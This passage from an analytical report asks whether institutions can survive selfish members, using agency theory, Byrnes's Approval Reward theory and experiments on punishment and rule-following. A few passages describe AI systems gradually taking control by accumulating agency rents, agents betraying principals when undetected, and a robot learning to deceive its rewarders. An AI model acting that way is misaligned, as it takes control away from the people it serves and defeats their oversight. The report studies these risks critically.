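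The model also works only if people are patient. Lie-Panis and colleagues cite research across 23 societies in which institutions worked better where people were more honest even when no institution rewarded honesty. They read this as support, though good institutions may also make people honest. In the model, people want a good name only because strangers will trust them later. People who enjoyed a good name for its own sake would contribute for that reason too, and an observer might not be able to tell the two motives apart.

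### Flat pay and the work nobody measures

Guardians can only enforce what a rule covers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes human contracts as usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. It gives the example of a contract for peas that does not settle what the buyer owes if the peas are rotten. A selfish worker would exploit every such gap. Paying him for results can make the gaps worse, as with the teachers and their pupils' test scores.

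Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why with a multitask model of a contractor who renovates a house. He divides his time between *t*₁, spent on things like courtesy and attention to detail, and *t*₂, spent on finishing punctually. The owner can measure only punctuality, so she pays him *αx* + *β*, where *x* is measured punctuality, *α* is the reward per unit of it and *β* is a fixed sum. He finds the two tasks equally tiring, so only his total time, *t*₁ + *t*₂, matters to him. They also assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if *t*₁ is zero.

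If *α* is even slightly above zero, the contractor earns more for time spent on punctuality but not for time spent on care. He gives all his time to punctuality, and the owner gets a job that is on time but worthless. If *α* is below zero, he ignores the schedule, which is also worse for her. If *α* is zero, he has no financial reason to prefer either task, and he divides his time as she asks. A fixed price is therefore the best contract of this form, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

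This works only if the worker does something for a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker may take pleasure in work up to some limit, and needs incentives only to go beyond it. In their model, extra work adds no burden until his total time reaches that limit. He collects *β* whether or not he works. If the limit were zero, he would do nothing under a fixed price and only punctual, careless work under a bonus, so no contract of this form would get the owner a job worth having.

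Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this assumption. They explain that economists usually assume, in models with a single task, that nobody works without incentive pay. That is harmless because it does not change the best contract, but with several tasks it can change the best contract completely. So a leading economic explanation of flat salaries depends on a motive that the salary does not provide. The motive need not be social, since a worker may find carpentry more pleasant than sitting idle.

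The model also depends on the worker following the employer's wishes when he has no reason of his own not to. This takes only a little goodwill, but a kickback gives him such a reason.

Employers can rely less on goodwill by changing the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the other tasks to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks does not draw effort away from the rest. Employers can also make the worker an owner. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while the manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit bonus for profit or sales. The franchisee looks after the restaurant's long-term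 value because he owns it.

They also cite a study of electronics manufacturers, in which how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. The study supports the theory's claim about measurement but does not test why salaried staff make an effort. Ownership has limits too. A selfish restaurant owner has good reason to keep his customers, but a selfish judge who owned her court and kept its takings would have good reason to sell verdicts.

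### Competition, spare resources and limited power

Competition weeds out corrupt firms much more effectively when new firms copy the survivors, but even then it takes decades. Suppose 10 percent of corrupt firms and 5 percent of honest ones fail each year. If half of all new firms are corrupt, the corrupt share eventually settles at a third. It is below half because corrupt firms last half as long on average, but it stops falling because new ones keep arriving. If new firms instead copy the survivors, starting from an even split, the corrupt share falls to 10 percent after about 40 years.

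Competition also has to punish bad conduct rather than good. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* is a reply to an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander described how competition can force people to give up anything that doesn't help them compete. A factory owner who pays higher wages may lose customers to rivals who pay less. If bribes win contracts, honest firms may go out of business.

Alexander also gave four reasons why such races have not already destroyed everything people value. One is spare resources, which allow people to do things that don't help them compete. Another is physical limits, such as the need for sleep, which make extreme exploitation unprofitable. A third is that firms and politicians often win by giving customers and voters what they want. The last is coordination through governments, professional bodies, social codes and anything else that combines agreements with a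 way to enforce them. Coordination raises the guardian problem again, but the other three don't depend on anyone's goodwill.

The need to please customers restrains a company only in what customers can see. In Alexander's example, a coffee plantation cannot let quality fall very far because it has to please its buyers, but it may still use a toxic pesticide they don't know about. This is the multitask problem at the level of a whole company, since the market rewards taste and price but not the things that nobody measures.

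Spare resources protect institutions more directly. The company in the earlier example, with 8 million dollars in annual profit, could lose 200,000 dollars to kickbacks and still have years to find the cause. A rival with a profit of 150,000 dollars would be losing money at once. Tight competition leaves firms with less to spare, which makes each one easier to destroy, but spare money also lets misconduct continue unnoticed. A court or tax office has no rival to replace it, so it depends more on reserves and on what its members can do.

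Limiting each member's power can stop even a wholly selfish clerk from taking bribes. At a 5 percent chance of conviction, his expected loss from taking a bribe was 20,000 dollars. If the company requires three clerks to approve each order and each faces the same risk, a supplier must pay more than 60,000 dollars in total to bribe them. A supplier who stands to gain only 50,000 from the order will not try. The company can keep the gain that low by capping the size of orders, but it must pay for three people's time where one might have been enough. None of the clerks has to be honest, but someone has to keep the approval rule in force, and that person could sell an exemption.

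*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander was too pessimistic because he seemed to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and suggests that assuming 95 percent would already change the outcome considerably. These figures are rhetorical rather than measured. Testing whether so small a change could matter that much requires models that include some norm-followers.

### Whether agency losses stay bounded

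Economists use "agency loss" to mean how much worse off a principal is than they would be with a perfectly loyal agent. An "agency rent" is what the agent gains beyond the pay they would have needed to take the job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses "agency loss" for the gap between what a principal intended and what an AI agent does. If agency losses always stayed modest, institutions could survive even if all their members were selfish.

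The economist Robin Hanson argues for something close to this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He thinks it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Economists have found that agency problems get harder when agents can hide what they know and do, results are noisy, agents are difficult to replace, or agents can coordinate, but they have not found that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still tend to produce limited losses. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable managers.

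Hanson was answering Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people want and humans gradually lose control. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether this required unusually large agency rents. He said it did not, because agents might accumulate ordinary rents and later use the wealth to gain influence or even to fight. The economic models estimate how much an agent can extract, but not what the agent does with it afterwards.

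A modest loss can add up. Suppose a steward starts with nothing and diverts 1 percent of his employer's fortune to himself every year, the two fortunes otherwise grow at the same rate, and neither man spends anything. The employer's share of their combined wealth after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*, so after 69 years the steward owns more than half. Human stewards usually retire, spend the money or leave it to children who spend it, which helps to keep an agent's gains from turning into control. Nobody designed this limit on power, and it would not hold for an agent that never retired or spent its gains.

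Carlier and Davidson also weakened one of their claims. They had written that agents would inevitably extract rents, but a reader pointed out that agents who compete for a job should bid their pay down until no rent is left. They changed the claim to say that the theory is consistent with agents extracting rents. They still thought rents likely in practice, because removing them entirely would take nearly perfect competition. Hanson objected that they had overstated his view. He had claimed only that people who predict a catastrophe should have to explain why their case differs from those economists have studied, not that the literature rules one out.

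Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, gave such an explanation in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He wrote that agents betray their principals as much as possible "when they can get away with it". Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals that can stop them. Carlier and Davidson agree that most of the economic models assume enforceable contracts. They think people would stop using AI systems if contracts with them turned out to be unenforceable, though one reader doubted that people would notice in time.

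Armstrong's objection applies to human institutions too. The employer's loss to the clerk is limited because an auditor may catch him, a court may convict him, and the company can replace him. If the auditor and the judge are as selfish as the clerk and can be bribed for a higher price, the same models no longer imply a limit on the loss.

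## The argument that social instincts hold institutions together

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of human motivation, thinks most auditors and judges would not take bribes. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that an inborn drive makes nearly everyone want to follow norms and punish those who break them, and that no set of rules could hold a society together without that drive.

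### A reward for imagined approval

Byrnes treats the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward signal. Pain lowers the signal, eating when hungry raises it, and he believes dozens of other inborn triggers also affect it. One of these triggers, which he calls Approval Reward, is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. When a clerk talks to a colleague he likes, he feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems unhappy. So he comes to want her to like him and what he does.

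The signal then extends to similar situations, including those where she is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes guesses that this happens thousands of times a day in most people, and he uses it to explain why a clerk may take pride in refusing a bribe that nobody else will ever hear about.

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts as well as to his visible conduct. A clerk who starts to plan a kickback imagines his colleague's reaction, feels bad at once and drops the idea before he works out that the bribe is worth 30,000 dollars to him. An ordinary reward would not have this effect. Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. He argues that the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and would be ready to deceive them.

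The reward also arrives immediately. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving for three months to buy a car. He thinks she already enjoys saving, because she is proud of her plan and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them, though most people would call it an unpleasant effort now for a benefit later. This matters for institutions because cooperating out of self-interest requires patience. A tax inspector who cares little about next year could still work hard on a long case if he feels proud of it today.

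Byrnes says the same drive makes people enforce norms, but this part of the theory is less developed. A reader of *Social drives 2*, his fuller account of Approval Reward from November 2025, doubted that the drive could start enforcement by itself. If people admire honesty, an honest person wins their approval, but someone who punishes a liar wins it only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. The drive would therefore give nobody a reason to start punishing in a group where nobody had done it before.

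Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed a fix. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents must choose one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice gets angry with her, although Beth has broken no norm. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn that anger at someone usually means dislike of what that person is doing. Carol, who admires Doris and knows she loves honesty, can then show Doris that she loves it too by getting angry at Ella for lying. Byrnes admitted that he had not worked out how Alice's brain comes to treat Beth as an enemy, and that scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons his theory requires.

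### Institutions designed for traitors

Byrnes begins his case against relying on rules with cryptocurrency developers, who he says often assume that everyone is a potential thief and that any group may be plotting against any other. Some of them have built decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as software on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single person can alter it. The software moves the money, so members do not have to trust a treasurer.

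According to Byrnes, DAOs have achieved little of note outside the blockchain world in about ten years, and hackers have occasionally robbed them on a large scale. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, has software that handles the bets well, but somebody still has to decide whether an event took place. He says this small contact with the real world makes the site vulnerable too.

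Software can enforce only what it can record. A DAO that bought paper could release payment when a delivery note arrived, but its software could not check whether the boxes held good paper or whether another supplier would have charged less. Someone would have to look in the boxes, and the supplier could bribe that person.

Byrnes then applies the same suspicion to a whole country. A homeowner who buys an alarm would have to ask whether the installer is a burglar and whether the people who vouch for the installer are accomplices. Soldiers could use their weapons to set their own taxes to zero. The programmer who built the tax office's website could steal the money and move to Dubai. Byrnes concludes that rules that can withstand cheating by anyone, including enforcers and large coalitions, have never existed, and he calls the hope of inventing them a "pipe dream".

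DAOs are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They are a young form of organisation, and their members are often anonymous strangers who can leave at any time, so they lack the long relationships that give selfish people a reason to be honest. In a society of traitors, distrust would also hinder conspiracies. Soldiers who wanted to abolish their taxes would first have to trust one another, and one of them might earn more by informing than from his share of the plot's gains. Byrnes does not ask whether general distrust would weaken institutions more than it weakened the conspiracies against them.

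He also offers evidence from existing institutions. A former boss of his, whom he considers a high-functioning sociopath, became head of research at a major American university and has held government posts. This single anecdote supports either side, because the man got past every check but the university presumably still teaches and does research.

Byrnes's stronger evidence comes from nation-building. Outsiders have repeatedly given corrupt, low-trust societies good constitutions without making them function like Switzerland. Russia's experience with privatization supports him. But if nearly everyone has Approval Reward, the drive can't explain why Switzerland is less corrupt than other countries. Byrnes replies that a country also needs the right norms, which take long and difficult work to establish. So even by his account, the drive is not enough to produce honest institutions, and much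 of the difference between countries comes from culture.

### The 99 percent estimate

Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people have an inner motive to follow and enforce norms, and that the rest are sociopaths or similar. He expects no future AI systems to have this motive. He claims that up to about 99 percent of a population can come to adopt a norm with pride, whatever its content, and will use their own resources to punish the few who break it. He does not claim that 99 percent of people are honest everywhere. But he thinks such a society can, with difficulty, get to the point where 99 percent of its police officers, judges, tax officials and armed soldiers are not corrupt. The honest ones can then find and remove the others.

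Byrnes offers no survey or count for these figures, so they are best read as rough guesses. Even if only 1 percent of people are sociopaths, more than 1 percent of judges might take a bribe, because a judge with normal feelings may have debts, or colleagues who all take bribes. *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (2000) models how a readiness to cooperate and to punish cheats could have evolved. It allows for a much larger minority without that readiness, 20 percent of the population in one simulation.

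If 1 percent of the company's 200 clerks are willing to take kickbacks, and each takes one, those two clerks cost the company $100,000 of its $8 million profit. If 20 percent are willing, 40 clerks cost it $2 million. But without auditors, nothing stops a willing clerk from taking a kickback every month, so the company still needs a way to catch him.

### How much honesty a conviction requires

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, not Byrnes's. Suppose that a dishonest clerk goes to prison only if an auditor, a prosecutor and a judge all do their jobs. Each is honest with probability *h*, independently of the others. A dishonest official always lets the clerk go, and the clerk pays nothing for the favor. Every audit finds the kickback. If the company audits a share *a* of its orders, the chance of conviction is

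*p* = *ah*³

The clerk, who cares only about money, takes the 50,000 dollars unless *p* is at least 12.5 percent. The company must therefore audit at least 0.125/*h*³ of its orders.

| Share of officials who are honest | Chance that all three are honest | Share of orders to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | 12.9% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 24.4% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 57.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 100% |

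As the share of honest officials falls, the number of audits needed to deter corruption rises slowly at first and then very fast. A country could make up for a fall from 99 to 90 percent with a third more audits, but no practical increase would make up for a fall from 60 to 50 percent. If fewer than half of officials are honest, no amount of auditing deters corruption.

Adding officials can make matters worse. If a conviction also needs an honest police officer and an honest appeals judge, the company must audit 21.2 percent of orders when 90 percent of officials are honest, and no audit rate works once the honest share falls below about 66 percent. But officials who duplicate each other's work help. If two auditors check each order separately and either can start a case, the chance that at least one is honest is 75 percent when half of all auditors are honest. The company then needs to audit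 66.7 percent of its orders instead of all of them. So good design can partly replace honesty, if the company pays for a second auditor and a dishonest auditor can't block an honest one.

The assumption that favors are free matters a great deal. If a dishonest official charges 50,000 dollars to drop the case, then at *h* = 0.5 the clerk's expected loss from an audit rises from 50,000 to 93,750 dollars, and auditing 53.3 percent of orders is enough to deter him. An official who charged the full 400,000 would deter him as much as an honest one would. The company would gain less from this deterrence than it seems, because officials who profit from kickbacks have a strong reason to want more of them.

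In practice, one official's honesty is also not independent of another's. Suppose that half of all districts have only honest officials and the other half only dishonest ones. A clerk who doesn't know which kind he lives in faces a 50 percent chance of an honest chain of officials, and auditing a quarter of orders deters him. But clerks usually do know, and in the dishonest districts no audit would ever lead to a conviction, so enforcement can stop altogether in some places even when the national average looks adequate.

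### Barnett's objection

Byrnes based this part of his argument on a 2024 comment thread in which he debated Matthew Barnett, a writer on the economics of AI. Barnett thinks that people rarely plan elaborate deceptions because such plans usually fail. Societies have developed laws and customs that punish cheats, so most people would usually lose by cheating. If cheating regularly succeeded, others would copy the cheats, and dishonesty would gradually become normal.

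Barnett's example is students who use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. Many started soon after it became available because it worked, although they knew it was dishonest. He expects schools to respond by changing the rules so that honesty is in students' interest again, for instance by having them do all their work under supervision without AI tools.

Barnett would therefore reject the assumption that *h* is a fixed trait of the population. On his view, an auditor is honest because selling cases doesn't pay, and she would soon stop being honest if it did. To include this in the clerk example, suppose any official can sell a case for 100,000 dollars, and a conviction for doing so costs 600,000. An automatic check of bank records, which bribes can't influence, exposes 30 percent of sales, and a conviction then requires an honest prosecutor and an honest judge. The expected loss from selling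 is 0.3 × *h*² × 600,000, or 180,000*h*² dollars, which exceeds the 100,000-dollar price only when *h* is above about 0.75.

If all the officials are selfish, the courts are vulnerable to the same kind of run as the Soviet ministries. A rumor that a third of them have started selling cases would cut the expected loss to 80,000 dollars, and the rest would have reason to join in. If 80 percent are norm-followers who would never sell, *h* cannot fall below 0.8 and the expected loss is at least 115,200 dollars, so the selfish 20 percent stay honest whatever rumors they hear. In this version, selfish officials behave well for the reason Barnett gives, but they keep doing so because of the norm-followers, as Byrnes argues.

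Byrnes answered Barnett partly by questioning how anyone could know that cheating fails. He said that he doesn't consider theft at all, so the risk isn't what stops him, and he bet that the same is true of Barnett. He thought that someone who studied how to get away with theft or fraud for months, as seriously as Barnett had studied economics, would find options with almost no chance of detection. The clerk with a 5 percent chance of conviction is an example, since he would profit from a bribe and still doesn't look for one. Barnett could reply that the real chance of conviction is higher, or that clerks think it is.

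Byrnes's claim about hidden opportunities is also untested. Some people search for them, and many end up in prison. He attributes this to a lack of skill, because sociopaths tend to be impulsive and bored by details. He may be right, but then criminals are poor evidence of how well a careful, selfish planner would do.

The two also disagreed about where norms come from. Barnett pointed out that people did not start out with property rights, contract law or banks, but adopted them because they worked and only later came to feel strongly about respecting them. He thinks inborn motives are mostly more basic, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees Celsius to one at 10. Byrnes agrees that the content of norms varies between cultures, but he considers it inborn to care how one looks to people one respects, even though this feels from the inside like doing the right thing.

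In a related discussion, Byrnes argued that usefulness alone cannot make people treat a rule as moral, because people follow many useful rules without condemning those who ignore them. For example, most people think shredding a dollar bill is foolish, but hardly anyone thinks it is wicked. Barnett suggested that people see rules as moral when others have taught them to. He added that seeing rules this way may itself be useful, because a person who believes stealing is wrong is easier to trust than one who has only noticed that it is against their interests.

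That suggestion brings Barnett close to Byrnes, since it makes the clerk sincerely honest. They still disagree about how long his honesty would last if cheating became advantageous. Barnett expects people to keep their habits for a while and then copy those who do better. Byrnes expects nearly everyone to keep punishing the cheats, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

Students who cheat with ChatGPT are Barnett's best evidence. Their inborn drives did not change when ChatGPT appeared, but many of them changed their behavior. Byrnes could reply that students care mainly about the opinion of classmates, who may not mind. That would defend his theory but weaken his estimate, because a drive that fails to stop so many people from cheating on homework would not reliably keep 99 percent of officials honest.

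Barnett's account has a gap too, because it doesn't explain who changes the rules. A teacher who insists on supervised work has more to organise and gets only a small share of the benefit when the school's grades regain their value. A selfish teacher would leave that work to others. *The Evolution of Norms* offers an answer that supports Barnett. Many sociologists have doubted that self-interest could explain why one person would punish another for harming a third. The paper argues that norms requiring such punishment can come from rational behavior, and that groups and institutions need these norms to keep behavior stable.

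### How a minority of punishers can be enough

Punishing is a burden whether people do it from self-interest or from principle, so it invites free-riding too. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who cooperate but never punish do better than those who punish. Economists call these non-punishers second-order free-riders. Punishing them as well raises the same problem as guarding the guards, because each group of punishers needs another to keep it punishing, without end. If punishing brings a private gain, it can spread at first, but it will become moderately common at most.

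Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) showed in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that the disadvantage of being a punisher shrinks towards zero as cheats become rare. Suppose that reporting a cheat takes one day and that honest staff share the work equally. In an office of 200 with two cheats, the other 198 lose about a hundredth of a day each. If there are 100 cheats, the remaining 100 lose a full day each. A large honest majority can therefore keep a few cheats under control with little effort. This doesn't explain how the honest became a majority, because the first few punishers in a group of cheats have a great deal of work to do.

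In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model groups of *n* people who stay together for 25 rounds on average. In each round, a cooperator gives up *c* to create a benefit *b*, which the group shares equally. In one main example, *n* is 18 and *b* is 2*c*, so a cooperator gets back only about 0.11*c* and, without punishment, would be about 0.89*c* better off free-riding.

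Before the first round, each punisher gives up 1.5*c* to signal that he is willing to punish. If fewer than a threshold number of others have signalled, he neither cooperates nor punishes, and loses only that 1.5*c*. If enough have, the punishers cooperate and together impose a loss of 1.5*c* on anyone who does not. That is more than the 0.89*c* a free-rider saves, so those they have punished cooperate from then on, apart from occasional lapses.

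Acting together also reduces how much each punisher loses. A lone punisher loses 1.5*c* for each target, while each member of a group loses 1.5*c* divided by the square of the number of punishers. Four punishers therefore lose about 0.09*c* each, or less than 0.4*c* in total. Boyd and colleagues justify this by noting that one person facing many is unlikely to hurt any of them. They also cite evidence from small societies that people gossip and gather support before they punish anyone.

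If groups form at random, a punisher does better than others only in a group with exactly as many punishers as it needs, because cooperation then depends on him. If there are too few, his signal that he is willing to punish achieves nothing, and if there are more than enough, he could stop punishing and still enjoy the benefits. The population therefore settles at a mixture of punishers and others. People who cooperate under threat but never punish do not drive the punishers out, because they need the threat to make them cooperate. People who signal but then fail to punish gain nothing, as long as signalling takes enough resources.

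A population with no punishers is also stable when groups form at random. But if group members are slightly related, at about the level researchers estimate for foraging bands, and *b* is 4*c*, a few punishers can spread through a population that had none, provided each needs no more than three others in order to act. When *b* is 2*c*, a few punishers cannot spread.

When the threshold is three others, so that at least four people in a group of 18 punish, groups achieve about two-thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring. Boyd and colleagues' account therefore requires far fewer principled people than Byrnes's 99 percent. The rest can be opportunists who cooperate because they would be worse off if they didn't. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, later found that the burden of enforcement falls much further if people punish only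 occasionally and doing so wins them future cooperation.

Neither result carries over easily to a purchasing department. In the 2010 model, everyone in the group can see who has failed to cooperate, but a clerk who takes a kickback hides it. Free-riders in the model also cannot bribe the punishers. The low figure of four in 18 probably applies best to small teams whose members watch each other work. A court or tax office that deals confidentially with strangers may need a much larger share of honest staff.

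The model also doesn't include feelings. Its punishers inherit a rule of behavior, which could come from Approval Reward, anger or a habit of obedience. Byrnes has suggested that evolution might have favored a drive over calculation because people plan badly, especially when young. Someone who simply wants to fit in may therefore gain more allies than someone who has to work out each time whether fitting in would be useful. He compares this drive to pain, since people who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries even though they know the consequences.

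### Punishment can stabilise bad norms

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, concluded that people can keep almost any norm in place, even one that benefits no one, if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. This limits what the argument in this section can prove about good institutions.

Suppose every clerk in an office pays 10 dollars a month into a fund that a corrupt manager wastes. A clerk who refuses faces harassment that costs him 30 dollars a month. Harassing him costs each colleague 1 dollar, but a colleague who doesn't join in is harassed too. So everyone pays and joins in any harassment, even though each clerk would be better off without the fund. No clerk gains by refusing alone, because he would save 10 dollars a month and lose 30.

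Byrnes accepts this, saying that people will proudly adopt and defend a norm "no matter what the norm is". In a corrupt court, the same 99 percent who would otherwise expel a corrupt judge would expel an honest one. If he is right, corrupt institutions should be as hard to reform as honest ones are to corrupt, and the failures of nation-builders are consistent with this.

It also makes sincerity a risk, because clerks who had come to believe that paying is right would resist abandoning the fund and think badly of anyone who proposed it. Selfish clerks have no attachment to the fund and would abandon it as soon as they could agree to stop harassing each other.

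### Whether the theory can be tested

The theory that people act to win approval may explain too much, because it fits honest and corrupt courts equally well. Under this theory, a clerk who refuses a bribe wants his colleagues' approval, one who takes it wants the approval of other colleagues who take bribes, and one who reports them all and loses every friend he has wants the approval of someone he admires who wasn't there. One reader of Byrnes reported that he had replaced the imagined person whose approval he sought with a fictional character he chose, and had then begun to feel proud of selfish acts. If people can change whose approval they imagine that easily, almost any behavior could count as seeking approval.

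Some of Byrnes's answers to readers have the same weakness. One reader asked why sociopaths, who supposedly lack Approval Reward, often seek high status. He replied that a different drive makes some of them want to dominate others, and that status can also be a means to other ends. Another reader said she felt almost no guilt but was extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. He suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it. He said he was speculating, but an explanation that allows for unnoticed guilt is hard to refute.

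The theory is also still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of why people like and admire each other, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading and referring readers to his newer posts on Approval Reward. This suggests that the current version could change as much.

The objection is weaker if researchers find out whom people admire before observing how the admirers behave. Suppose two purchasing departments have the same pay and audit rate, and every clerk knows the rate. In one, the most respected buyer says privately that kickbacks are harmless. Byrnes's theory implies that more clerks there will take kickbacks, including new clerks who have discussed the subject only with him. If deterrence alone keeps clerks honest, the two departments should not differ, and finding no difference would count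 against Byrnes's theory.

It is harder to tell Approval Reward apart from other inborn or learned motives that also make people follow norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes one rival explanation with considerable academic support, in which people have mental mechanisms for learning the rules around them, obeying them and punishing those who break them. These mechanisms seem to work quickly and automatically. They need not depend on admiration, so a clerk might enforce a rule about travel receipts even though nobody he respects cares about it, whereas Byrnes would expect him to let it go.

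An institution may work equally well whichever of these theories is correct. The clerk is convicted if the auditor, the prosecutor and the judge each refuse a bribe, whether they refuse because they want approval or because they are simply attached to rules. The calculation depends on how many such people there are and whether they stay honest once they could gain by cheating.

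## Laboratory experiments on cooperation, punishment and rule-following

How well honest officials can restrain dishonest ones depends on how many honest ones there are and on what they do when honesty costs them money. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure both in the laboratory, where they can keep participants anonymous to one another, remove every penalty and let people earn real money by cheating. Anyone who behaves well under those conditions must have some motive other than fear or profit.

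### Contributing to a common project

In a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6, while the group receives 1.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens. If one keeps her 20 and the others contribute all of theirs, she ends with 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44 and they get 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. A selfish player who plays once contributes nothing, whatever she expects of the others.

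In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000) had 112 students play ten rounds of this game, and ten more in which they could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what everyone had contributed. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members every round. In the changing groups, players contributed an average of about 4 of their 20 tokens without punishment and between 11 and 12 with it. In the stable groups, the average was between 7 and 8 tokens without punishment and 17 with it. Players reduced a free-rider's earnings more the further his contribution fell below the group's standard.

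In a stable group, people may punish free-riders just to get them to contribute more next time. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, removed that motive by ensuring that none of their 240 students met the same person twice. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. About 84 percent of the students punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and about three-quarters of the punishments were by above-average contributors against below-average ones. Most students said they would feel considerable anger if they met a free-rider.

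A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 by doing so. To cancel that gain, the other three need to spend only 4 tokens between them, or about 1.33 each, but each would still do better to leave the punishing to the other two. Many people evidently punish anyway, which supports Byrnes's claim that people enforce norms at their own expense. However, most of the punishments in the second study came from people who had contributed more than the person they punished, so they may have acted out of anger at being exploited rather than a wish for approval. An auditor who reports a clerk usually has no such reason for anger, because she has lost nothing herself.

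Without punishment, contributions usually fall from round to round. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) found a likely reason. They asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players, and paid them according to their answers. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent were free-riders who never gave anything, and 14 percent gave more up to a point and then less. When Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) repeated the exercise with 140 students, they classified 55 percent as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free-riders. Thöni and Volk (2018) reviewed 17 replications and found that roughly three-fifths of participants were conditional cooperators and one-fifth were free-riders.

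One free-rider can drive down contributions in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose three cooperators contribute 10 tokens each in the first round and a fourth player never contributes. In every later round, each cooperator gives the average of what the other three players gave in the previous round. Each cooperator's contribution falls to 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third, 3.0 in the fourth and 1.3 by the sixth, even though none of them has become more selfish. Some of the cooperation measured in experiments may also result from confusion, because Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) found that many people matched the contributions of computers, which had no use for the money.

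Players sometimes punish the people who contribute most. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran a public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Players punished free-riders everywhere, but in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston. With punishment available, the average contribution was about 18 tokens in Boston and less than 6 in Athens. Revenge is a plausible reason, since punished free-riders may retaliate against the high contributors who probably punished them. The results agree with Boyd and Richerson's theoretical finding that punishment can stabilise almost any norm, including one that penalises a group's most helpful members.

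### Obeying a rule that serves no purpose

A player who contributes tokens may want to help the group, hope for something in return, or believe that sharing is the rule. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to isolate the last motive in experiments with 14,034 participants. They recruited most participants between 2014 and 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

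Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then over a finishing line. She started with 20 units of money, worth one dollar in total, and lost one unit every second until she finished. The light turned green after 12 seconds, and waiting for it cost her 50 to 60 percent of her money. The experimenters told her that she could pass the light whenever she liked and would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for green. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, nobody else gained or lost by it, and the experimenters could not identify her.

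Of the 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70.0 percent waited. Another 2,762 first had to answer two questions about what they would earn by waiting and by not waiting, and 57.8 percent of them waited. The lower figure is probably the better measure, because some people in the first group may not have noticed that waiting reduced their earnings. But it could be slightly too low, since the questions directed attention to money.

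To test whether people wait out of a habit learned on the road, Gächter and colleagues gave 1,251 others a version without a traffic light. The rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and 59.7 percent obeyed. The rate was 60.2 percent among 103 students in a Nottingham laboratory, 58 percent among 363 Americans from another website and 55 percent among 192 Swedes. Other researchers used a task that requires no patience. They told people to put balls in a blue bucket although a yellow one paid more, and 56 percent of 1,138 participants in five countries followed the rule.

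### Separating the motives

Gächter and colleagues distinguish four reasons for following a rule. A person may respect the rule itself, may gain or lose money by following it, may want to do what others do or approve of, or may care about the people it protects. They call this framework CRISP and write it as

rule conformity = *f*(respect for rules, extrinsic incentives, social expectations, social preferences)

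In the basic task, the incentives favor breaking the rule, and breaking it harms nobody. The remaining reasons to follow it are respect for the rule and social expectations, which can influence people even when they are alone.

The expectations were strong. The researchers asked 99 people who had not done the task to rate how appropriate most others would find each choice, and paid them if their answer matched another rater's. Nearly 80 percent rated waiting as very appropriate, and 90 percent rated jumping the light as somewhat or very inappropriate. Another 95 people guessed what percentage of participants had waited, and the median guess was 60 percent, close to the true figure.

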